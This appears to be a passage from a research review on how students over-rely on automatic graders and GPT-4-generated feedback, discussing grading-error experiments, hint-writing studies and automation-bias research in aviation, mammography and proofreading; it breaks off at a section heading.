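In 2021, about 600 students in an introductory course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python and described in plain English what the code did. An automatic grader, a simple statistical model based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, marked each description right or wrong. It was correct about 87% of the time, roughly as often as the course's teaching assistants. Whatever the mark, the same screen showed model answers and sometimes a labelled diagram of the code, so a student whose wrong answer was marked right could still discover the error.

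Li and colleagues recruited volunteers from this course for their 2023 study of grading mistakes. After exclusions, 36 students worked through six problems in an online survey, and 29 worked through eight problems on a video call with an interviewer, who asked how they used the feedback. In each setting, the researchers made grading mistakes more common by marking every answer to two problems right and every answer to two others wrong. They told the students about this only at the end.

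The students then solved slightly altered versions of the same problems, without feedback and with a small payment for each correct answer. Most versions reversed an operator, for example from "less than" to "greater than". A student who had understood the original could solve the new version, but one who had memorised a model answer would get it wrong.

Li and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment because researchers can't randomly assign students to write wrong answers. Before collecting data, they drew a diagram of the effects they expected. In the diagram, the mark affects how long a student looks at the feedback, whether she judges her own answer correctly, and whether she solves the altered problem. Time spent on the feedback can also affect her judgement, and both can affect whether she solves the problem.

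Weaker students write more wrong answers and also do worse later, so in a raw comparison, differences between students would look like an effect of the grader. The researchers adjusted for the student, the problem, its place in the sequence and the student's confidence in her answer. To estimate the separate steps in the diagram, they also adjusted for other factors, such as how much the student already trusted the grader. The results could still be wrong if the diagram omits a factor that matters.

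The table gives the predictions for a wrong answer, first if the grader correctly marks it wrong and then if it marks it right.

| Setting | Student recognises that her answer was wrong | Student solves the altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 75% → 20% | 37.2% → 16.3% |
| Interview | 73% → 37% | 40.3% → 28.8% |

In the survey, marking a wrong answer right cut the odds of solving the altered problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) to 0.36 times what they would have been, with a 94% interval of 0.23 to 0.48. In the interviews, the figure was 0.58 (0.41 to 0.74).

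The survey probably exaggerates how much marking a wrong answer right affected students' judgement of their own work. Students could click a button to report that the grader may have made a mistake, and if they didn't, the researchers assumed they agreed with the mark. A student who paid no attention therefore counted as recognising her error if the grader had marked her wrong, and as missing it if the grader had marked her right. This part of the analysis excludes the 17 of 36 students who admitted that they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. In the interviews, students had to say whether they thought their answer was correct, and marking a wrong answer right still halved the share who recognised their error.

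Over-reliance explains only part of this gap, because students whose wrong answers were marked right also got no warning that they had made a mistake. A comparison group that saw the model answers without any marks would have separated the two effects.

### Why the wrong answers survived

Students spent less time on the feedback when the grader marked their answers right. In the survey, marking a wrong answer right reduced the average time by 1.4 seconds, from only 4.8 seconds. In the interviews, it reduced the time by about 20%. Interviewees often skipped or skimmed the model answers after a "correct" mark, and many said they did the same with homework. One noticed that a wrong answer had been marked right by reading the model answers, but said the usual reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

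Students who spent less time on the feedback were less likely to notice their error, but this explains only part of the effect. Even when students spent the same time on it, marking a wrong answer correct cut the odds that they would recognise the error to 0.24 times the usual level in the interviews and 0.09 times in the survey. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias against admitting a mistake after a "correct" mark. Many interviewees read the model answers and then said that their own wrong answer was "similar". Some had misunderstood the code and noticed only that the wording was similar. Others had the right idea but had expressed it too vaguely for the course's standards, and argued that the meaning was the same.

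A simpler explanation is that students trust the mark. The grader is right nearly nine times in ten, so its marks are fairly good evidence, and a student who can't tell whether two sentences mean the same thing has some reason to go by them. The study can't distinguish this trust from an unwillingness to admit mistakes.

When a wrong answer was marked right, students who realised they were wrong had about 2.7 times the odds of solving the altered problem in the interviews, and 3.5 times in the survey, compared with students who didn't. Time spent on the feedback had no detectable effect on the later result except by helping students notice the error. When students got the altered problem wrong after such a marking error, 60% of their answers repeated the original mistake or contained more errors than before. Another 26% were better but still contained some of the original mistakes. The remaining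 14% would have been right for the original problem, possibly because the student had memorised a model answer. All of this happened within one session, so the study doesn't show how long the misunderstandings lasted.

### Stronger students

In the survey, students who expected an A in the course noticed 18% of the wrong answers that were marked right, while the others noticed 28%. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so believed the grader more readily. Having a wrong answer marked right also lowered their predicted chance of solving the altered problem more, from 45% to 19%, compared with a fall from 24% to 11% for the weaker students.

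In relative terms, though, the two groups lost about the same, since the chance of success fell by slightly more than half in both. A mistaken pass also reduced the odds of recognising an error by a similar proportion in each group. This suggests that the stronger students were generally worse at spotting their own errors, rather than more swayed by the grader's approval. That would be overconfidence rather than over-reliance. The "stronger" group was also large, since about 68% of the participants expected an A.

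Stronger students benefited more from noticing that a wrong answer had been marked right. One interviewee who understood very little Python agreed with the grader by default because they couldn't judge whether it was right. They learned little from the model answers, even when the grader correctly marked their answer wrong. This student was not over-relying on the grader, since they would have done no better checking the answer themselves.

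### Right answers marked wrong

False alarms had a larger effect in the survey than in the interviews. In the interviews, a false alarm lowered the predicted probability of solving the altered problem from 67.1% to 61.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the survey, it lowered the probability from 67.0% to 36.3%, a bigger drop than mistaken passes caused there, although this result comes from only 19 false alarms. Li and colleagues think that having to explain their reasoning aloud protected the interviewees.

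The false alarms mostly made students' wording worse. In 23 cases, a student got the altered problem wrong after a false alarm, but in 22 of them the new answer still showed that the student understood the code. After one false alarm, a student concluded that an answer need not name the list the code works on. The course required the name, and the student got the altered problem wrong for leaving it out.

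Marking a wrong answer right often left students with a wrong idea of what the code did. Li and colleagues therefore advise teachers whose main goal is learning to reduce these errors first, even though this usually means more right answers are marked wrong.

### Missing ideas in science essays

School students reacted in a similar way to feedback on longer writing. *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, 2024) studied 238 eighth-graders in the American Midwest who designed a roller coaster in a simulation and wrote an essay about the physics behind it. A program called PyrEval searched each essay for six ideas, such as the law of conservation of energy, and showed the student a chart with a green tick next to each idea it found and an orange question mark next to each one it did not. The students used the chart to revise their essays.

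The researchers randomly chose 60 students who had submitted both drafts, 20 for each of the three teachers, and checked the first drafts by hand. PyrEval had made 360 checks, six per essay, and 91 (25%) were wrong. The table shows how often students then addressed an idea, by adding it or changing what they had written about it. The figures for correctly reported gaps are calculated from the paper's totals.

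| | PyrEval reported the idea missing | PyrEval reported the idea present |
|---|---|---|
| The idea was missing | 81 cases, of which students addressed 58 (72%) | 67 cases, of which students addressed 15 (22%) |
| The idea was there | 24 cases, of which students addressed 22 (92%) | 188 cases, with no figure for revisions |

If each missing idea counts as an error, PyrEval flagged 81 of the 148 errors and missed 67, a recall of 55%. Of the 105 errors it flagged, 81 were real, a precision of 77%.

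The 22% and the 92% both show that students followed the program. They left most of the gaps it marked as correct and nearly always revised an idea it wrongly flagged. If they had relied on their own reading, they would have worked on the 67 gaps and left the 24 sound passages alone. Revising after a false alarm may still have been sensible, because PyrEval had more trouble with unclear writing, and a sentence the program misjudges may also confuse a reader.

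The 22% is harder to interpret because a student who leaves out an idea may not understand it well enough to add it, with or without a chart. But the chart named all six ideas, so students could check their essays against it.

The students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and the researchers asked them to consider a column in the chart headed "My Confidence" when they revised. *NLP-Enabled Automated Feedback about Science Writing*, by Kim, Puntambekar and colleagues, describes how the researchers produced such labels in the same project. They tested PyrEval on a set of training essays and labelled its accuracy on each idea as high, medium or low. A label therefore showed how well the program usually detected an idea, but a student couldn't use it to determine whether the tick on her own essay was wrong. Dey and colleagues don't report whether students were more likely to question ticks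 with a low confidence label, so it is unclear whether the column had any effect.

After adjusting for the teacher and the score on the first draft, Dey and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.026, so the odds of addressing a mistaken tick were about 97% lower than for a false alarm (the paper says 99%). The main test treats the 91 mistakes as independent, although many came from the same students, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why students addressed 22% of mistaken ticks but 92% of false alarms.

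The study found no clear effect on learning. Among the 34 students who received at least one mistaken tick and took the physics test both before and after the unit, those who ignored more of the ticked gaps tended to score lower, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The sample was small and the students took the same multiple-choice test twice, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

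*Factors Influencing Students' Perceptions of Automated Feedback and Their Impact on Revision*, a larger PyrEval study of 339 eighth-graders by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, found that each additional tick on the first draft lowered the odds of a substantial revision by about 24%. Students with more ticks also thought the feedback was more useful. But a student whose essay really contains all six ideas has less to revise, and this analysis doesn't separate correct ticks from mistaken ones.

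### Mistakes students don't expect

Students have little reason to check a "correct" mark if they don't know it can be wrong. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, interviewed 22 students and surveyed another 49 about the Illinois grader as it worked in spring 2020. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had never considered that it might mark a wrong answer correct. Only one reported experiencing this, and none had heard of it from other students.

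| | Actual figure | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the grader passed | 15% | 17% |
| Right answers that the grader rejected | 10% | 48% |
| "Right" marks that were correct | 76% | 85% |
| "Wrong" marks that were correct | 94% | 55% |

Students' average estimate of the rate of mistaken passes was close to the truth, but they gave it only after the researchers had raised the possibility, and 15 of them put the rate at zero. Students also believed that a "right" mark was more reliable than a "wrong" one, when in fact "wrong" marks were far more reliable.

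"Right" marks were less reliable because most of the answers were wrong. The figures imply that about 65 of every 100 answers were wrong. The grader would pass about 10 of those and about 31 of the 35 right ones, so almost one pass in four was a mistake.

The course gave students little reason to suspect that the grader had accepted a wrong answer. The instructor had tuned it to pass more wrong answers because rejecting right ones seemed more harmful. In a lecture introducing the grader, the instructor called it "not bulletproof" and asked students to report correct answers that it didn't accept. After exams, staff regraded answers it had marked wrong but never took back points it had awarded by mistake. Students complained on the course forum about correct answers marked wrong, but they had no incentive to report points they hadn't earned.

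Students also had trouble telling whether the marks they disputed were wrong. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined a 2019 midterm exam in which students saw correct answers after their last attempt and could then appeal. The AI grader denied credit to 203 students. Sixty-nine appealed, and only 4 of them had given a right answer. Of the 134 who didn't appeal, 3 had.

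Azad and colleagues conclude that students could not reliably tell whether the grader had mis-scored them. The evidence is thin, because the grader had wrongly denied credit to only seven students. Four of the seven appealed, compared with a third of the students whose answers were correctly marked wrong. The 65 unjustified appeals suggest that many students couldn't see what was wrong with their answer even when shown a correct one, though some may have appealed just in case. The study has no data on whether students recognised when a wrong answer had been marked right, because students don't appeal when they are given credit.

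Repeated attempts can lead to more wrong answers being marked right. On the same exam, students had three tries at the question. Among those who hadn't given a right answer, the share who had received credit anyway rose from 14.9% after the first try to 32.9% after the third. Some students kept changing their answers until a wrong one passed, and they may well have left the exam believing it was right.

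### Graders built on language models

All of these programs are older or simpler than today's language models. Nobody appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with a language-model grader, but several recent studies cover parts of the question.

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of code-explanation problem with a grader built on GPT-4. They randomly assigned 155 students to use the grader either as it was or after learning how it worked and how accurate it had been. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 for the others. The study measured attitudes and did not test how students responded to grading mistakes.

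Students again received advice about only one kind of mistake. They were told that the grader was occasionally wrong and that they could therefore reword an answer it had marked incorrect, but they got no such advice about answers marked correct. In comments afterwards, 27 of 97 students complained that the grader was too strict. Only one called it too lenient, in reply to a question about positive experiences. Orgill and colleagues also found more trust in the grader than earlier studies had, perhaps because students have become used to AI. If so, students may now be even less likely to question a wrong answer marked correct.

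Students also overlook errors in written feedback from language models. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) offered participants in the German Physics Olympiad feedback from GPT-4o on their solutions, in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*. The model received a detailed description of what a good solution to each problem should contain, but 20% of its feedback still contained errors, which the students often didn't notice. The students had entered the competition and used the tool voluntarily, so they probably didn't miss the errors because of a lack of interest in physics.

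In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students had to judge whether ChatGPT's comments on programs were correct. They struggled unless both the code and the comments were simple, and some believed comments about problems that did not exist. Many of those who judged correctly had run the code, which isn't an option with an essay.

A language model may also make it harder for students to notice that a wrong answer was marked right. The Illinois grader showed correct sample answers next to every mark, so a student who read them carefully had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A language model often writes its own explanation, which may repeat the mistake in the mark. Herklotz and colleagues audited GPT-4's comments on statistics exercises and distinguish errors that most students would notice from wrong explanations that sound convincing. In six comments,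 for example, GPT-4 explained when to use two measures of correlation but left out that one of them, Spearman's, also works for ranked data. A student still learning the difference would have had little chance of noticing the omission, though the study did not test how students reacted.

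## Experiments in which students write hints with AI help

In 2023, Singh, Brooks and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Michigan in which students wrote hints about incorrect programs. In each experiment, some students worked without AI, while others had a hint from GPT-4 to work with. Comparing these groups comes closer to showing whether students miss errors because they over-rely on AI or because the errors are hard to find. Given the date of the experiments, the AI hints probably left out more than a current model's would.

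### Revising a hint from GPT-4

In *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI* (2023), Singh, Brooks and colleagues studied 72 students in an online master's course on data visualisation. Many were mid-career professionals, and their average age was about 32. The students did one hint-writing task in each of the first two weeks. Each task showed them a correct and an incorrect solution side by side, with the chart that each program drew, for an assignment they had just finished.

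About half the class wrote the first hint alone, while the others revised one from GPT-4. The two halves swapped for the second hint. The researchers warned students that the AI hint could be incorrect, incomplete or both, and that they were responsible for checking it. Students got full marks for completing the task, regardless of the hint's quality.

Every participant saw the same two incorrect programs. The first had a major mistake, such as using the wrong mean and standard deviation to plot a statistical curve, and a minor one, such as leaving the axes unlabelled. The second had one major and two minor mistakes. GPT-4's hint for the first program covered every mistake. Its hint for the second covered the major mistake but left out at least one of the minor ones. Two of the researchers wrote the scoring rules, which included a 1-to-7 rating of each hint's usefulness.

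| | Wrote alone | Revised the AI hint | The AI hint itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: named every mistake | 48% of 31 students | 66% of 32 students | yes |
| First task: average usefulness | 4.90 | 5.41 | 6 |
| Second task: named every mistake | 19% of 36 students | 25% of 24 students | no |
| Second task: average usefulness | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4 |

Students who saw the incomplete AI hint were slightly more likely to write a complete hint (6 of 24) than those who worked alone (7 of 36). If the incomplete hint had made students stop looking, they might have been less likely to do so. But with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 27. The group with the AI hint also had a slight advantage because some students did only one of the two tasks. As a result, 17% of this group came from the lowest of three bands of earlier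 scores, compared with 25% of those who worked alone.

Counting complete hints can also hide over-reliance, because a complete hint must name both the flagged and the unflagged mistakes. Suppose 60% of the students working alone found everything that GPT-4 flagged, and a third of those found the rest. Then 20% of their hints would be complete. If every student with the AI hint kept the mistakes it named but only a quarter found the rest, 25% of their hints would be complete, even though they were worse at finding what the AI left out. Singh and colleagues don't give separate figures for the unflagged mistakes, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

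### Why the students' hints resembled the AI's

In both tasks, most of the revised hints were about as useful as the AI hint. Singh, Brooks and Wang later summarized this result in *The Impact of Student-AI Collaborative Feedback Generation on Learning Outcomes*, writing that students "got biased" and that inaccurate AI hints led to inaccurate student hints.

However, the students who worked alone also did much worse on the second task. Their share of complete hints fell from 48% to 19%, while the share among students with the AI hint fell from 66% to 25%. The second program had more mistakes, and its assignment did not include the first one's reminder to label axes and plots. GPT-4 received the same assignment text, so the missing reminder may have made the task harder for both the model and the students. This shared difficulty could explain much of the resemblance between GPT-4's hints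 and the students' hints.

Unnecessary information is slightly better evidence that students copied from the AI. In the second task, 54% of the revised hints contained information that the program's author didn't need, compared with 33% of the hints that students wrote alone. GPT-4's hint also contained such information, which the researchers thought might distract learners. In the first task, GPT-4's hint again contained unnecessary information, but 16% of the revised hints did, compared with 23% of those that students wrote alone. Neither difference was statistically significant.

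Students also left out mistakes that GPT-4 had named. The first AI hint covered every mistake, yet about a third of the students who revised it handed in a hint that left out at least one. They may have disagreed with GPT-4, rewritten its hint carelessly, or thought that an unlabelled axis wasn't worth mentioning. A student who doesn't report a mistake may therefore still have seen it.

Singh and colleagues suggest screening AI hints for quality before students see them. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023), by Phung, Singh, Brooks and others, describes a validation step that does this by simulating a student. The weaker GPT-3.5 tries to fix the program ten times with GPT-4's explanation of the mistakes and ten times without it. The real student sees the hint only if the explanation raises the success rate by at least 25 percentage points, or if at least half the attempts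 with it succeed and the success rate is no lower than without it. But the system asks GPT-4 for a hint about only one bug, so a hint that passes may still leave other bugs unmentioned.

### What students thought of the AI hint

Of the 51 students who did both tasks, 55% preferred having the AI hint. Some said it gave them a direction to start from. Others didn't trust it or found it narrowed their thinking, and one complained that "GPT-4 pigeonholes me into a thought process" based on what its hint included, whether or not the hint was right.

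After each task, the researchers also asked students whether they would like to do a similar exercise in a future course. The half of the class that worked alone first and then had the AI hint was keener both times (87% said yes, then 91%) than the half that did the reverse (71%, then 75%), so having the AI hint made little difference.

Of the students who saw the incomplete hint, 96% found the task at least somewhat helpful for thinking critically about GPT-4's answers, but three quarters handed in an incomplete hint.

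One student wanted to investigate the program on their own first and "then maybe" see GPT-4's response. The researchers also recommended trying this order and made it one of the conditions in their next experiment.

### Working alone, with on-demand help or with deferred help

The team's second experiment, published in 2026, took place in an online data science course with 101 graduate students. The mistakes in the chickenpox example come from this course. In the experiment, 97 students took part in the first week and 95 in the second. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three groups. One group wrote hints alone. The on-demand group could click a button at any time to see a hint from GPT-4. The deferred group first wrote a hint alone, then read GPT-4's hint and revised their own.

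Each student compared a wrong program with a correct one. According to Singh and colleagues, the correct program was the student's own submission, or the instructor's solution if that submission was wrong. Software then picked the most similar wrong program from earlier classes' submissions. This left fewer irrelevant differences between the two programs, so the mistakes were easier to see.

GPT-4 received the assignment, the correct program and the wrong one, so it had the rule against rounding when it failed to mention the rounding mistake. The prompt also asked for a hint of under 100 words that would not give away the full solution, so GPT-4 may have detected the mistake but left it out to keep the hint short.

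The researchers used 25 AI hints of varying quality, one for each wrong program. They scored these hints with the same rubric they used for the students' hints. The first part of the rubric covers how many mistakes a hint names and whether it adds anything unnecessary, with a larger penalty for information that could harm learning. The second part covers whether the hint is specific, well phrased and free of repetition. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 1, for a hint that names no mistake, to 7, for a hint that a teacher could use as it stands.

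None of the AI hints scored 7. Seven scored 6, one scored 5, thirteen scored 3 or 4, and four scored 1 or 2. A low score doesn't always mean the hint missed mistakes, because a hint that names them all but is vague, badly phrased and misleading on another point would score 2.

| | Alone | On-demand help | Deferred help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in week 1 and week 2 | 30 and 28 | 39 and 38 | 28 and 29 |
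| Hints that named no mistake | about 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time in week 1 | 11.1 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 27.7 minutes |
| Median time in week 2 | 10.1 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Students with AI help were much less likely than students who worked alone to hand in a hint that named no mistake. Part of the gap may reflect effort rather than ability. Some students who worked alone wrote vague hints that missed trivial mistakes, and the researchers think they rushed to collect the points for completing the task.

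### The mistakes that GPT-4 left out

Students in both AI groups struggled to find mistakes that the AI hint did not mention. Most of these were logical mistakes and hard to spot, but some were trivial, such as the rounding mistake, which most students in both groups failed to report. The researchers call this potential over-reliance when they report the result, but in their discussion they treat over-reliance as something they observed.

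The evidence doesn't support the stronger wording, because the paper doesn't count how many unflagged mistakes each group found. Students working alone may have missed the rounding mistake just as often. Nearly half of their hints named no mistake, so many of these students must have missed it if it was in their program.

Missing the hard logical mistakes is even weaker evidence of over-reliance. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* gives an example from a similar exercise on chickenpox and vaccination. The program should count children who had at least one dose of the vaccine, but for boys it counts only those who had exactly one. It runs without an error message, gives the right answer for girls, and is off by only about 5% for boys. A student could read the code carefully and still miss the mistake, with or without an AI hint.

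The failure to report the rounding mistake is more suspicious, because the instructions ruled the mistake out and each student had a correct program to compare with the wrong one. But some students may have seen it and thought it too small to mention, as may have happened with the minor mistakes in the data visualisation course.

The on-demand group also included many students whom the AI hint can't have misled in this way. About 20% never opened it, and another 17% opened it but seem to have disregarded it, since they didn't report mistakes it had correctly explained. If these students also missed the unflagged mistakes, lack of effort is a more likely cause than too much trust in GPT-4, though some who disregarded the AI hint wrote good hints of their own.

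The deferred group offers a better test, because the researchers kept both versions of each student's hint. If the rounding is missing from the first version, the student missed it or left it out before she saw GPT-4's help. The AI could still be partly responsible if she searched less carefully because she knew help was coming, or if she would have found the mistake on a second reading but only checked what GPT-4 had named. The paper doesn't report how many of the unflagged mistakes appeared in the first versions.

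It does describe one student who included the fix for a mistake in her first version and deleted it after reading the AI hint, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned that mistake. This is the clearest sign of over-reliance in either experiment, since she had already found the problem without help. But it is one case among 57 pairs of hints, and she might have deleted the fix for another reason, such as to shorten the hint.

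Other researchers could do the missing count, because the team published the students' hints, the AI hints and the wrong programs. The numbers for each program would be small, though. The class wrote 192 hints about 25 programs, an average of fewer than eight per program, of which only two or three came from students working alone. Combining the results for all 25 programs might still show a large difference between the groups.

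### Benefits and costs of deferred help

Students with deferred help wrote better hints than students who worked alone. The difference was 1.1 points on the seven-point scale, controlling for the week and for whether the program had one or several mistakes. For on-demand help, the difference was 0.75 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage of deferred help remained significant (p = 0.01), while that of on-demand help narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

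The researchers report no significant difference between the two AI groups, and their estimates differ by only about a third of a point, so the results don't show that deferred help is better than on-demand help. When the researchers looked only at whether hints named the mistakes and avoided unnecessary information, students with deferred help again did better than those working alone (p = 0.03), and no other difference was significant.

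The AI groups also differed in more than timing. Everyone with deferred help had to read GPT-4's hint and revise their own, while a fifth of the on-demand group never opened it. If those students failed to name any mistake about 45% of the time, as students working alone did, the rate among on-demand students who opened the AI hint would be about 20%, rather than the overall 25%. That is closer to the 12.5% in the deferred group. A fairer comparison would require both groups to read the AI hint.

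Deferred help also took longer. In the first week, students in that group spent more than twice as long on the task as the others, partly because they had to write two hints. The researchers suggest that the extra time also reflects deeper thinking. By the second week, the time difference was small and no longer statistically significant. Students may have become more efficient, or they may have put less work into the first version because they expected an AI hint. The researchers couldn't tell which, since they didn't time the two versions separately. They also didn't adjust for time or report hint quality by week, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted once the time difference shrank.

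About 52% of students with deferred help improved their hints after reading GPT-4's, often by pointing out mistakes they had missed. For another 32%, the quality stayed about the same. But 39% made at least one change for the worse, sometimes alongside improvements. In the on-demand group, about 17% of hints showed harmful effects of this kind.

The revisions mostly harmed how the hints communicated rather than which mistakes they named. One student's first version asked what the column for age at vaccination represented, which left the program's author something to work out. After reading GPT-4's hint, the student rewrote the question to name the column that the program should have used. Other students added repetition or irrelevant detail. The instructions to revise their hints in light of GPT-4's may have encouraged students to change hints that were already good. The researchers expect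 newer models and better prompts to avoid much of this harm.

### Test scores

The students took a ten-question test on basic Python before the hint-writing tasks. A six-question test on course concepts and debugging followed the tasks, but a printing mistake in the syllabus led some students to think it was optional, and only 62 of the 97 took it. The 27 on-demand students among these had scored somewhat lower on the first test, so the researchers kept only the 20 whose scores were closer to those of the other groups.

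| | Alone | On-demand help | Deferred help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Average first test score (out of 10) | 7.80 | 7.55 | 7.60 |
| Average second test score (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

The two tests covered different material, so the lower scores on the second don't mean that students forgot anything. The on-demand group did worst, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). A rough 95% interval for the gap between the students who worked alone and those with on-demand help runs from −0.2 to 2.1 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as a fifth of the marks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the table, the researchers would have needed a little over 50 students in each group.

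Only about half of the deferred group took the second test, and those who did may have been more conscientious than those who didn't. Two short writing tasks are also a small part of a course, so any effect on the test was probably small.

*The Impact of Student-AI Collaborative Feedback Generation on Learning Outcomes*, an earlier account of the same experiment, makes a stronger claim in its abstract, which says that deferred help "can lead to better learning outcomes" than on-demand help. The slides for that work report the same non-significant result but conclude only that students can "possibly" learn more by thinking first, which is closer to the evidence. Even a clear difference in scores would not show whether students had become better at finding errors that an AI leaves out, because the test did not measure that separately.

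### Students' opinions of the three designs

Most students in all three groups found the tasks useful for practising debugging and would do them again in another course. Most students in both AI groups agreed that the tasks helped them think critically about ChatGPT's responses, though about 10% of the on-demand group did not. Deferred help was somewhat less popular than the other designs, perhaps because it was unfamiliar and took more work. A few students wrongly suspected that the university was collecting their hints to train language models.

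The students who worked alone were the most willing to do the task again and valued it most as debugging practice, although they had written the most hints that didn't identify a mistake. They may not have known how poorly they had done, because the researchers didn't give any of the groups feedback on their hints. Without feedback, students in the AI groups also didn't learn after the first week which mistakes GPT-4 had left out, so they began the second week with little more reason to check its hints.

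## Why students accept the feedback and stop looking

Students often fail to look beyond AI feedback even when they know it can be incomplete. A hint draws their attention to the mistakes it mentions, and they may take the absence of further comments as a sign that the rest is correct. Students also trust the feedback because it is fluent, beginners often know too little to doubt it, and checking takes effort.

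The best evidence on attention and missing comments comes from people monitoring simulated flights or reading X-rays, so applying it to AI feedback on coursework is an inference. Researchers have studied trust and lack of knowledge in students using language models, but mostly by giving them false statements rather than feedback that left errors unflagged.

### Looking where the hint points

The hint on the chickenpox program points out the wrong column and the wrong denominator. While the student works on them, she isn't reading the line that rounds the answer. Some clinicians who screen women for breast cancer face a similar problem when they use software that marks suspicious areas on the X-rays. They still have to examine the rest of the image before deciding whether to call a woman back for tests.

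In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 sets of X-rays, half of which showed cancer, along with the software's output. They chose the cases so that the software was wrong on about half of the cancers, an unusually large share. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software. The readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers added the second group to clarify unexpected results from the first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

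In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) also studied cases in which the software missed the cancer and marked other areas. These cases are the closest match to an incomplete hint. But those marks were false alarms, whereas the hint on the chickenpox program correctly names two mistakes, so the student has better reason to spend her time on those mistakes.

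People can miss a problem by looking in the wrong place. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, suggest that people may also see a warning sign but want stronger evidence before acting on it, because the software hasn't marked it. They add that dealing with false alarms leaves less time for the search. This can cause even someone who distrusts the software to miss a problem.

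A student might likewise read the rounding line, doubt it slightly, and let it go because the hint doesn't mention rounding. The student in Singh and colleagues' experiment who deleted a fix after reading GPT-4's hint may have done something like this, but the experiment did not distinguish students who never looked at a mistake from those who saw it and dismissed it.

### A missing comment taken as approval

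Skitka's experiments for NASA tested what undergraduates do when an automated aid gives no warning. Eighty of them used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had the aid, which announced these events and recommended what to do.

There were 100 events over eight simulated flights. The aid gave no message for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail in either way and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

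| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six without a message | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed only 3% of the six events, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid missed about 41%. (Skitka's discussion of the results implies 35%, and the statistical test seems to cover only 64 of the 80 students, but the gap is large either way.) This is much clearer evidence of over-reliance than any classroom study has produced, because the researchers also measured how often students without the aid caught the same events.

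Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about the "seductively comforting displays" of modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, since it was right about the other 88 events. And recognising a gauge in its red zone requires no expertise, unlike recognising a logical mistake in a program.

Overestimating the aid doesn't explain the missed events. It announced 94% of the events, but on average students thought it announced 81%.

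Telling people about the problem didn't prevent it either. In a second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator with the aid, alone or in pairs. One group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They averaged 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. But neither the training nor a second crew member significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 across all groups.

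Students who have learned to doubt the AI may still miss errors it did not flag, because they can check each message as it appears but have no cue to check when a message is missing. A warning that an AI hint may be incomplete doesn't provide that cue either.

Students also have some reason to feel reassured when the feedback passes over part of their work. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues point out that people who use a good detection tool learn, correctly, that an unmarked area is usually fine. Suppose each of the 20 lines in a program has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a tool flags 80% of mistakes and never raises a false alarm. The chance that an unflagged line is wrong is then

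0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

If the tool flags four lines, however, there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the other 16 is wrong. A student can reasonably assume that any one unflagged line is probably correct, but not that all 16 are.

Proofreaders who use a spelling checker also choose whether to accept its feedback or keep looking for errors. Government Technology describes a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. The software missed mistakes such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

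| Average number of errors | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Students with higher verbal test scores | 5 | 16 |
| Students with lower verbal test scores | 12.3 | 17 |

The stronger students lost most of their advantage when they used the checker. With only about eight students in each group, the exact figures mean little, and the totals don't separate the errors Word failed to underline from the others. In a CBS News report, Dennis Galletta, one of the researchers, blamed too much trust in sophisticated software.

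Students in the older study still revised the content of their essays when they used the checkers. Students may take a missing comment as approval only for the things they think the tool checks, and a spelling checker seems to cover mistakes like "role-out" but not weak arguments.

A passing test gives even more reassurance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with basic Python skills to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, the researchers planted a "silent defect", a mistake in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. One participant, who ran some tests and the required check, reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was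 correct."

The study had no group that reviewed the code without AI or without the checks, so people may have missed some of the 43 defects because they were hard to find. The share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

### Trust in fluent explanations

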